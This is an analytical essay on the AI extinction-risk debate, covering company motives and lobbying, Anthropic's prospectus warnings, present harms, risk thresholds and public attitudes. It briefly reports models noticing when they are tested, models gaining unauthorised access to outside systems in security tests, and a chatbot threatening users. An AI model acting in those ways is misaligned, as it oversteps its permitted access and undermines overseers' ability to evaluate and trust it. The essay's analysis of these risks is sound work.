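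This evidence suggests a motive but does not settle the question, because a start-up that needs attention may gain more from frightening people than a company with millions of customers would. In September 2024, when OpenAI was far larger, Altman's essay "The Intelligence Age" named only one specific drawback, disruption to jobs. A critic can say he dropped the warnings once they had served their purpose, and a defender can say commercial pressure made him hide a real fear. If critics count every change of tone as proof of cynicism, their claim about motive is as hard to disprove as the extinction risk they dismiss.

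### What the companies lobbied for

Lobbying is better evidence because it affects what a company must do. In May 2023 Altman asked for federal licensing, which would probably have burdened small rivals more than OpenAI. The same month he said that OpenAI might "cease operations" in the European Union if it could not comply with the AI Act, though he withdrew the threat within days. Kayser-Bril's theory predicts this pattern of asking for rules on future systems while resisting rules on present ones.

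California's SB 1047 was a clearer test because it dealt with the catastrophes the companies had warned about. Under this 2024 bill, developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train would have had to follow a written safety plan and be able to shut the models down. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for amendments that weakened it, then told the governor, Gavin Newsom, that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Musk supported it. Newsom vetoed it, arguing that it could burden the state's AI companies and that it focused on the largest models when smaller ones could also be dangerous.

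OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 makes the extinction warnings look less like a request for binding law. Still, a person can fear extinction and think a particular bill is bad, and OpenAI said it preferred federal rules. Most of the incumbents opposed the bill, which also counts against the theory that they wanted regulation to keep out competitors, since they would have had reason to support a bill that protected them.

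Anthropic endorsed a milder law, SB 53, which California passed in 2025. The law mainly requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Anthropic already published a framework, so it had little to lose by supporting the bill. Since then, Brockman has helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that fights strict state AI laws, while Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that supports regulation. Critics who attribute one motive to the whole industry would overlook this difference between the companies.

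Some employees have risked much more of their own money. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to promise not to criticise it, although he expected to lose shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI later dropped its threat to take departing employees' shares. Coxon left Anthropic before receiving any of his shares. Their decisions strongly suggest that both men were sincere, but neither man set his company's policy or wrote its public warnings.

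### The warning to Anthropic's investors

In September 2026 Reuters reported that a confidential draft of Anthropic's share prospectus warned of existential risks to humanity, and the public version in October kept the warning. Nolan points out that Anthropic also told investors that this concern exists "within our organization". Some readers took the warning as proof that the company is sincere, while others saw it as more advertising.

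The risk section of Anthropic's prospectus is long. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reports that the draft had about 80 pages on risks and 48 on the business, while the prospectus of SpaceX, which owns xAI, had about 38 pages on risks. According to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, the public version has almost 70,000 words on risk, compared with fewer than 16,000 in Meta's. But much of the section covers ordinary business problems such as cloud contracts, debts and a dispute with the Pentagon, so its length doesn't show how much Anthropic fears extinction.

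The warning is weak evidence of what Anthropic's leaders believed, because the company had a legal reason to include it either way. In the United States, investors can sue if a prospectus leaves out an important risk. Amodei had already given his p(doom) in public, so a careful lawyer would have wanted the prospectus to mention the danger. Leaving it out would also have been weak evidence, since a lawyer might have considered it too speculative to include.

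The warning should barely change anyone's view of whether Anthropic's leaders sincerely fear extinction, as some invented figures illustrate. Suppose you think it equally likely that they do and that they don't. If sincere leaders would include the warning 95% of the time, and insincere ones 85% of the time on legal advice, reading it should raise your estimate of their sincerity from 50% to about 53% (0.95 / (0.95 + 0.85)). Strong evidence of sincerity has to be something an insincere person would rarely do, such as giving up a fortune. If five in 100 sincere employees would do that, but only one in 1,000 insincere ones, seeing an employee do it should raise your estimate of that employee's sincerity from 50% to 98%.

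Anthropic does present itself as the right company to handle the danger. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that the company claims to take a different approach from a typical company. But other parts of the filing are poor advertising. Anthropic admits that its models may notice when it is testing them, which limits how well it can judge their safety, and that their abilities may grow faster than its safeguards. It also discloses that four of its models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests, and warns that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident.

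Investors may care more about these admissions than about extinction. In the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026), Trevor Noren of Sage Road Research, an investment research firm, said the more immediate question was what misbehaving models meant for Anthropic's ability to grow.

### Sincere people can be wrong

Evidence about people's motives can't show whether AI could kill everyone. Fire insurers profit from the fear of fire, but fires are still a real danger. A researcher who gives up a fortune to warn about AI may also be mistaken. Calo knows many of the people who signed the 2023 statement and thinks most are sincere. He still puts the risk low because he sees no obvious path from today's models to a system that could form a hostile intent or escape every attempt to contain it.

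A speaker's motive matters mainly to people who have to rely on the speaker's word, as most of the public does. O'Donovan and colleagues say we should be sceptical of people who assess a technology in which they have a financial or political stake. They also cite research in the sociology of technology suggesting that people closest to a technology are usually less certain about it than people one step removed. On that view, confident warnings and confident reassurances from a chief executive both deserve extra suspicion.

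One way round the problem is to listen to people who do not work for the companies. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, say that most signatories of the extinction statement were academics outside industry, including the two of them. More than 100 professors of AI signed it, as did Hinton, who had left Google, and Bengio, who worked at a university. Brauner and Chan helped to organise the statement, so they are defending their own work, but anyone can check the signatories' employers.

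Academics can also have a stake in these warnings. Calo suggests that scientists gain importance if people believe their subject could end the world, and some professors consult for AI companies or receive money from them. But the theory that companies invented the danger to sell products does not explain why so many people with no products to sell also believe in the danger.

### Harms with names and numbers

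A separate criticism is that extinction warnings distract from present harms. Replying to the letter that asked for a pause, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, Bender and two colleagues wrote for DAIR (2023), the research institute Gebru founded, that the harms of AI are "real and present" and result from what people and companies do with automated systems. They wanted regulation to focus on transparency, accountability and preventing the exploitation of workers.

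In Scientific American, Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna list wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, wage theft through management software, and discrimination in housing and health care. These harms have identifiable victims. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 and held him for about 30 hours after facial recognition software wrongly matched him to a shoplifter. The Dutch tax authority relied on automated risk profiles when it wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud, and its demands for repayment pushed many into poverty.

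Researchers can also measure such harms and work out how to reduce them, whereas nobody can show comparable results for work on extinction. One American health system chose patients for extra care with an algorithm that used past spending as a stand-in for illness. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients, so the algorithm underestimated their needs. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, who reported the problem in 2019, calculated that correcting it would raise the Black share of patients selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The Williams case led to a 2024 settlement in which Detroit's police agreed not to arrest anyone because of a facial recognition match alone.

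In June 2023 more than 150 researchers and policy specialists, including Gebru, signed a statement through a conference on fairness and accountability in computing. They said the field already had tools to "design, audit, or resist" harmful systems, and urged governments to use them, according to VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement*. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* similarly argues for addressing documented suffering first, partly because this work would also give people many chances to stop a dangerous system before it became uncontrollable.

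Deborah Raji, a computer scientist and fellow at Mozilla, objected to the ranking itself. She asked why something should have to be an existential risk to matter, and why people preferred a story about saving the world to one about helping the next person. O'Donovan and colleagues think a few technology leaders and prominent scientists dominate the debate, and that the field of AI safety has put speculative dangers ahead of immediate ones that fall unequally on different groups. To them, the finding that 3% of researchers named existential risk as their main worry suggests that the debate does not represent the profession.

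Critics sometimes go further and say that a hypothetical danger does not belong beside real ones. Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at Hugging Face, told Vice it was misleading to put AI on a level with climate change and pandemics, which are already affecting millions of people. But the statement also compared AI with nuclear war, and a full nuclear war is hypothetical too. Governments prepare for it because it would be so destructive. The stronger form of the criticism is that money spent on a measured harm has a fairly predictable result, while money spent on preventing extinction might achieve nothing.

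### Does one concern crowd out the other?

Many critics assert that attention to extinction has reduced attention to present harms, but few have tried to measure this. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the argument from newspaper articles, blogs and a *Nature* editorial. Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, so he is not neutral.

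In their reconstruction, talk of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype and investment.
- It lets technology executives dominate policy while they argue for regulating themselves.
- It helps companies keep public discussion on the future.
- It leads politicians to write laws for systems that do not exist yet.

If it does these things, the argument goes, it must distract from present harms.

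Swoboda and colleagues find little support for any of the four. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT explains the growth better than talk of doom does. Executives have long dominated policy in other industries, such as tobacco and energy, usually by minimising risks. Newsom vetoed the bill on catastrophic risk but signed several on deepfakes, and President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses. Google searches about AI ethics held steady or increased, and organisations working on it kept their funding.

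This is a good answer to anyone who says that politicians have forgotten present harms, but a weaker one to the claim that present harms would otherwise have received more attention. Interest in present harms can rise even while extinction stories divert a lot of attention from them. Suppose newspapers published 100 articles a year about AI's dangers, 80 of them on present harms. If ChatGPT doubled the total to 200 and extinction stories cut the share on present harms to 60%, articles on present harms would rise from 80 to 120. Without the extinction stories, they might have reached 160.

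The institutions governments have built pose a bigger problem for Swoboda and colleagues' view. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* criticises Britain for setting up a taskforce, now part of its AI Security Institute, to concentrate on extreme and hypothetical risks. When the government gave the institute its present name in February 2025, it said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. This looks like the crowding out that critics describe, but the government explained the change in terms of national security and crime, and gave the institute new work on fraud and child abuse images, which are present harms. It is hard to say how much fear of extinction influenced the decision.

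### What happened when people read the headlines

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether stories about extinction make ordinary people less concerned about present harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants (9,300 American and 1,500 British). Some participants read five headlines and short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that only the subject matter would differ.

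Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table shows the effect of the extinction headlines on these ratings. The last column gives the p-value, which is the probability of an effect at least this large if the headlines made no difference, adjusted because the researchers tested many hypotheses.

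| Rating | Study and scale | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | Study 1, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Below 0.005 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | Study 1, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.005 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Study 2, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
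| Likelihood of immediate harm | Study 2, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. They did not consistently make people less concerned about immediate harms, and in the first study they made people think AI was more capable of causing those too. In every group, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

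The exception is the second study, in which people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower. After adjustment, this result just misses the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. The third study did not find the same effect, and its figures imply a plausible range of about −0.2 to +0.4, which excludes a fall as large as 0.42. The studies differed in that half the participants in the second were British and each rated only one statement of each kind. The paper's title slightly overstates these mixed results, but the results make a large and general distraction effect unlikely.

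The experiments cannot show the effect of years of such headlines, because participants read five and answered straight away. They also provide little evidence about institutions. A person can rate every danger nine out of ten, but a regulator with 100 staff who moves 20 of them to extinction risk has 80 left for everything else. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, similarly treats the result as evidence against the idea that the warnings distract individuals, but leaves open how they affect political agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

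Studying institutions would require different data, such as the time legislators spend on each subject, the grants foundations make and the staff companies assign. Little of this is public. Anthropic's prospectus gives no figure for safety spending. The company has said that about 6% of the computing power for its AI research went to safety work in a sample week in July 2026, but that figure does not show how much of the work concerned extinction or what the money would otherwise have paid for. The big developers' safety frameworks set no thresholds for bias or job losses, which fits the critics' account.

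### Remedies that serve both concerns

People worried about present harms and people worried about extinction have less reason to compete if one measure can reduce both dangers. Brauner and Chan think the two dangers share causes. One is that developers cannot reliably make AI systems behave as intended, which can produce a biased hospital algorithm now and could later produce a system that escapes control. Another is competition, which encourages companies to release products too early. Brauner and Chan give the example of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which threatened and insulted users after a rushed launch.

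They propose independent audits, public oversight of computing power, human control of critical decisions and more money for safety research outside industry. Auditors have already found bias in facial recognition, and they could also look for signs that a model is evading supervision. Under mandatory incident reporting, a regulator that collected reports of wrongful arrests and dangerous medical advice could also collect reports of an agent breaking into another company's servers.

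Present harms may also make later catastrophes more likely. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political damage from existing systems could worsen other threats to humanity. For example, a society that cannot agree on basic facts might respond badly to a pandemic. If so, even someone who cares only about extinction would have a reason to work on misinformation, though the paper does not estimate how strong that reason is.

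Alondra Nelson, a former science adviser to President Biden, signed the June 2023 statement on present harms but also shared a working group's view that both present harms and uncertain future ones need urgent attention. Agreeing on this is easier than funding both, because the work requires different resources. An audit for discrimination needs data about how a system treats different groups, while an audit for help with biological weapons needs biologists and secure facilities. Swoboda and colleagues mostly reject the distraction argument but accept that there may be some trade-offs. They note that removing biased and abusive material from training data might make a model fairer but, on some views of existential risk, would do nothing to keep a more powerful system under control.

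## Why the same risk is judged differently inside and outside the laboratories

Most survey respondents accept that AI could do enormous harm, as do the laboratory staff who have spoken publicly. Outsiders are not consistently more frightened. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, members of the public put the chance of a deadly or very costly AI-driven event by 2050 at 35%, half the superforecasters' 70%. LeCun and other sceptics reject the danger of extinction, and nobody has surveyed laboratory staff properly. But people who agree there is some danger still disagree about what a stated probability means, how much risk is acceptable, who may accept it on behalf of others, and which danger deserves attention first.

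### What a researcher means by 10%

Axios suggests that a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand inside a laboratory for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, while people outside hear a safety warning. It asks readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety telling them before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that Boeing still does not know how to make it safe.

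An aircraft maker can base its risk estimates on millions of flights, but an AI researcher has no such record. If she puts the chance of human extinction at 10%, that figure may be an average over theories she cannot choose between. Suppose she thinks there is a 20% chance that superintelligence is very hard to control, in which case humanity has an even chance of dying out, and an 80% chance that it is easy to control and the danger is negligible. Her overall figure is 10% (0.2 × 0.5), even though she thinks the actual risk is either 50% or close to zero.

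At one imaginary airline, every aircraft has a 10% chance of crashing on each flight. At another, one aircraft in ten has a cracked wing and will certainly crash, while the others are perfect. A passenger who boards at random faces the same 10% risk at both and should refuse to fly with either, but the second airline can inspect the wings. A researcher whose 10% estimate of extinction risk expresses ignorance is in a similar position to the second airline. That is a reason to investigate before going further, but it should not reassure the public. Outsiders who take the number as a safety warning therefore understand it fairly well. They are more likely to go wrong by assuming that somebody has measured it.

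The public's estimates can be misleading in the same way. The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin have found that people often say "50%" when they mean that they have no idea. The Harvard audience that Kestin and Soares surveyed gave a median answer of around 50% before the talk, but some of them may have been just as uncertain as a researcher who says 10%.

The way pollsters collect answers also affects the results. In the survey behind *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024), people gave the likelihood that AI leads to human extinction "in the next decade or two" by moving a slider in steps of one percentage point. Someone who thought the chance was one in 10,000 had to choose between zero and 1%, which is a hundred times higher than their actual estimate.

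Specialists' figures are also hard to interpret. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds. The 272 participants rated 24 kinds of risk. According to the trade publication PPC Land, they gave 18 of these at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, such as one that kills more than a million people, by late 2030 if nothing changes. If those 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85% or higher (1 − 0.9¹⁸). The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave at most a 25% chance by 2031 to an event that kills just 50 people or causes $100 billion of damage. The two sets of estimates can be reconciled only if the 18 risks overlap heavily or the panels understood the questions very differently.

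### Can anyone test the estimates?

Nobody can check a probability of extinction against the outcome, because extinction would leave nobody to do the checking and survival would not prove a 10% forecast wrong. Even a decade of survival would barely help to distinguish a high estimate from a low one. Someone who initially thought risks of 10% and 0.1% per decade equally likely should, after surviving the decade, still give the higher figure a 47% chance of being right (0.9 / (0.9 + 0.999)). *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) says that no "objective" probability of doom is available, and lists estimates from below 0.01% (LeCun) to above 95% (Yudkowsky), with Christiano at 46%.

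Parts of an estimate are easier to test. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, criticise present methods for relying on selective testing and undocumented assumptions. They want to adapt a technique that engineers use for nuclear plants and spacecraft, which traces each route from a fault to a disaster. A researcher might reach 10% by multiplying four judgements:

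| Step | Chance, if the earlier steps have happened |
|---|---|
| Superintelligence arrives within ten years | 50% |
| It is misaligned | 50% |
| People fail to stop it | 80% |
| Everyone dies | 50% |

Evidence on the first three steps could arrive well before any disaster. If progress stalled and she cut the first figure to 10%, her total would fall to 2%. The fourth step has no such early test, so some of the disagreement would remain whatever the evidence on the first three.

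The Forecasting Research Institute's results suggest that experts' estimates of catastrophic risk depend heavily on how fast AI progresses. If AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, the median expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity by 2100 at 2%. If AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030, the estimate is 10%. People will know by 2030 which description is closer, and a forecaster who gave the same estimate for both would need to explain why.

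The institute also asks for forecasts that it can score soon. Its experts gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Days after the survey closed in June 2026, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension did not count because Anthropic had already released the models. Applying the question this strictly prevents forecasters from stretching it afterwards to claim success. If laboratory staff published their estimates step by step and added a few predictions like this one, outsiders could at least see whether two people who say 10% fear the same thing.

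### A hundred times the British limit

Even people who agree on the number may disagree about whether to accept it. A 10% chance over ten years, spread evenly, is a yearly chance r that satisfies

(1 − r)¹⁰ = 0.9

which gives r = 1.05%. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, published its approach to such risks in 2001. In HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, the limit for a member of the public who has a risk imposed on them "in the wider interest of society" is a 1-in-10,000 chance of death a year. The laboratory figure is about 105 times higher. It is also ten times the limit for workers, who at least chose the job.

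The table converts some well-known estimates in the same way. Metaculus, a forecasting website, estimates the chance of extinction or near-extinction, and the table uses only the part that *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) attributes to AI. The researchers' figure includes permanent disempowerment, which would not necessarily kill anyone.

| Estimate | Chance per year | Compared with HSE's limit |
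|---|---|---|
| 10% within ten years (Hubinger's minimum) | 1 in 95 | 105 times |
| 10% within 30 years (Hinton's lower figure) | 1 in 285 | 35 times |
| 5% within 100 years (median AI researcher) | 1 in 1,950 | 5 times |
| 3% by 2100 (Metaculus) | 1 in 2,460 | 4 times |
| 0.38% by 2100 (median superforecaster) | 1 in 20,500 | Half |

Only the last estimate is below the limit. Spreading the risk evenly is also generous, because most people who fear superintelligence expect little danger before it arrives and much more afterwards.

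HSE's limit is less rigid than the comparison suggests. HSE describes its figures as guidelines to apply with common sense, and says they rarely decide a case because most industries do far better. For example, the yearly risk to the public from gas in the late 1990s was about one in 1.5 million. *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, by the safety consultants Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, argues that people often misuse such targets.

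HSE has a separate limit for accidents that kill many people at once. A single industrial site should have no more than a 1-in-5,000 chance per year of killing 50 or more. If the permitted frequency fell in proportion to the number of deaths, an accident that could kill eight billion people would have to happen no more than once in 800 billion years. No test could demonstrate that, and HSE meant the rule only for major industrial sites.

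### Do the benefits change the limit?

A technology that might cure most diseases arguably deserves a looser risk limit than a chemical works. HSE takes an activity's benefits into account, but mainly when the risk is below its limit. It notes that electricity kills some people every year but saves many more by lighting homes and running life-support machines. Above the limit, HSE would rule out an activity whatever its benefits, unless there were "exceptional reasons" to keep it.

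AI's benefits would have to be exceptional to outweigh a 10% risk of extinction over a decade. That risk would add about 1.05% a year to the ordinary chance of dying, which HSE puts at about 1% a year averaged over a lifetime. Even an AI system that eliminated every other cause of death would therefore leave people no safer during that decade. Someone who thinks the danger will come only once, while the cures will last for centuries, could reasonably accept this. But waiting for safer methods would mostly delay the cures rather than prevent them, so the danger has to be compared with the harm caused by the delay.

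*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes how maritime regulators took aviation as a model of acceptable safety, calculated how much benefit it produced per death, and applied the same ratio to ships. They measured benefit by company revenue, which would suit AI badly because fundamental scientific discoveries may bring their developers little income.

The paper objects to a numerical limit mainly because AI risk estimates are still unreliable and a company facing a limit has a reason to produce a low estimate. For now, it recommends using limits to inform decisions, for instance about which dangerous capabilities should trigger extra safeguards. It also argues that regulators have more right than companies to set the limits.

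HSE's figure of one in 10,000 seems most useful for deciding who has to justify themselves, since it is too crude to settle whether anyone should build superintelligence. A developer whose own staff put the risk a hundred times higher should have to justify it to someone outside the company with exceptional reasons. Even a risk as low as the superforecasters' estimate would not automatically be acceptable, because HSE requires risks in the range below its limit to be as low as reasonably practicable. That normally means reducing them until the cost of going further is grossly out of proportion to the benefit.

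### Who chose the risk

People judge risks by more than their size. In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr estimated that the public accepts risks from voluntary activities, such as skiing, about a thousand times greater than those from involuntary ones with similar benefits. The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues later found that people also fear a hazard more, and want it regulated more strictly, if it seems uncontrollable, could kill many at once, or distributes its dangers unfairly. New and poorly understood hazards worry them as well. The British study *Valuation of health and safety benefits* cites research by Slovic and others showing that people fear some causes of early death considerably more than others.

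In one of Slovic's best-known comparisons, members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, ranked nuclear power the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies. Experts ranked it twentieth, because their judgements followed the yearly number of deaths. AI does not fit that pattern, because experts have no yearly count of deaths to follow and some of the people closest to the technology are among the most frightened.

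Extinction from AI has nearly every feature that Slovic associated with dread. The risk is also involuntary, unlike using AI, because a person who never opens a chatbot faces the same chance of extinction as one who uses it all day. Laboratory employees would die too, but they chose the work, and they receive salaries and shares that most people exposed to the risk do not. They may still feel that the risk is imposed on them, since many believe that rivals would build superintelligence even if they resigned.

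Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, reports a survey that asked 933 Australians how much AI risk they would accept, which is more direct than inferring it from nuclear power. Of the respondents, 94% expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, and half would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. About 80% would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority would support a delay of 50 years.

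The aviation answer is the least informative, because people can want AI to be safe without giving anything up. The 4,000 in the title comes from comparing expected deaths. Aircraft accidents kill about 150 people a year, and 4,000 times that is 600,000. But aircraft accidents kill a few people in most years, whereas AI might kill nobody for decades and then hundreds of millions at once.

The refusal of a 1% risk is more revealing. Someone with 40 years left to live who accepts the offer has a 99% chance of living 60 more years, or 59.4 on average even if a catastrophe killed her at once. If she cared only about her own life expectancy, she should accept any risk up to one in three. People who refuse at 1% must be thinking of something else, such as their children, everyone else's lives, or whether AI companies would keep the promise. But the half who did not refuse may include many who would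 accept a risk far above aviation's. A 1% risk spread over a century is almost exactly HSE's limit, and the same risk spread over ten years is about ten times that limit.

Someone who expects great benefits from AI can still sensibly support the ten-year delay. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, cutting the risk by 4.5 percentage points saves 360 million lives in expectation. The delay would then lead to more deaths than it prevented only if AI could have prevented over 60% of the deaths in those ten years. If the catastrophe would kill a tenth of humanity, that threshold falls to 6%, and the case for waiting is much weaker.

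Noetel argues for stronger regulation, the survey covers only one country, and its respondents did not actually have to give anything up. Still, the results suggest that many people would reject a bargain that a developer might think generous.

Society has ways to accept a risk on people's behalf. HSE based its limit for accidents with many deaths on the industrial installations at Canvey Island, on the Thames. Parliament discussed reports on the danger to people living nearby, and after improvements ministers judged the remaining danger just tolerable. Those ministers were answerable to voters, although residents did not each consent. The UK government's *Managing risks to the public* also advises officials to find out what concerns the public and why. Much of the anger at Coxon's "gambling with our lives" may be about the lack of a comparable decision on superintelligence.

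An experiment could show how much people's acceptance of a risk depends on who decides to take it. Researchers could offer three randomly chosen groups the same 1% risk and the same benefits, but tell one that a company would decide, another that an elected government would, and the third that there would be a referendum. If acceptance rose sharply when voters decided, people would be objecting largely to the lack of consent, whereas if it hardly changed, they would be objecting to the risk itself. Asking laboratory staff the same questions would show whether they really tolerate more risk.

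### Which danger comes first

The insiders who warn of extinction mostly fear systems that nobody can control. More of the public fears what people will do with AI, and worries about jobs, privacy and untrustworthy companies are closer to everyday life. In Noetel's survey, only 23% of respondents trusted technology companies to ensure that AI is safe. When asked what stops people from using AI, 57% named privacy and 32% distrust of the companies.

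Some specialists share these worries. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* quotes one participant in the Delphi study who called the centralisation of power "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the companies that develop AI are often best placed to collect its benefits. Other participants wrote about the energy that large models consume and inequality from job losses.

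*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, while messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. The paper attributes this to people avoiding thoughts of death, underestimating exponential growth and struggling to connect extinction with their own lives. The test measured what might move people to act, so it does not show that they think extinction is impossible.

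### Amodei on jobs and water

In a footnote to his January 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that the public was right to worry about AI displacing workers but misguided about AI's water use, which he called "not significant". National figures mostly support him on water. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that all American data centres directly consumed about 17 billion gallons in 2023. Irrigation consumes that much in about six hours, according to the US Geological Survey's 2015 figures. Including the water consumed in generating the data centres' electricity, the total equals about three days of irrigation. Even if direct use had grown fivefold since 2023, it would equal little more than one day of irrigation.

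Data centres can use a large share of a town's water even though the national total is small. In 2021 Google's data centres used more than a quarter of the water in The Dalles, a small city in Oregon. A resident of a dry town may therefore be right to object to a new one. Amodei also chose the weaker of the public's two main complaints, since opponents of data centres mention electricity more often than water. The same laboratory found that data centres used 4.4% of American electricity in 2023 and expected the share to reach between 6.7% and 12% by 2028.

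The evidence on jobs was mixed when he wrote. In 2025 the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used payroll records to compare occupations by their exposure to AI. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed ones since late 2022, while older workers in the same occupations had mostly kept their jobs. Yale's Budget Lab looked at the whole labour market that autumn and found no discernible disruption.

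Amodei agrees with the public mostly because he expects AI to disrupt half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Future employment figures will make this forecast far easier to check than a forecast of extinction. He also has a stake in the subject, because Anthropic needs data centres and sells the systems that might replace workers.

### Remedies that people can share

People with different fears can still want the same safeguards. Noetel recommends mandatory safety testing, independent audits, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. Nine in ten Australians said such measures would increase their trust, and laboratory staff have asked for some of them too.

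Other remedies would address only one group's concerns. Privacy rules, retraining and higher taxes on AI companies might answer many of the public's complaints without making superintelligence easier to control. Better control could even make job losses worse, because employers would trust AI with more of their work. Amodei criticises proposals to ban data centres for not addressing the real concerns. A ban in one county would mostly move the building elsewhere, but a national limit on computing power could slow frontier training. People might support such a limit because of their electricity bills, even if they don't believe AI will cause extinction.

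Pollsters rarely make people choose between remedies for AI's risks. They could ask the public and laboratory staff how they would divide $10 billion among safety research, defences against engineered diseases, help for displaced workers and enforcement of privacy law. If both groups divided it similarly, their different fears would matter little in practice. But if staff put most of it into safety research and the public put most into helping displaced workers, a government could satisfy one group while barely addressing the other's main worry.
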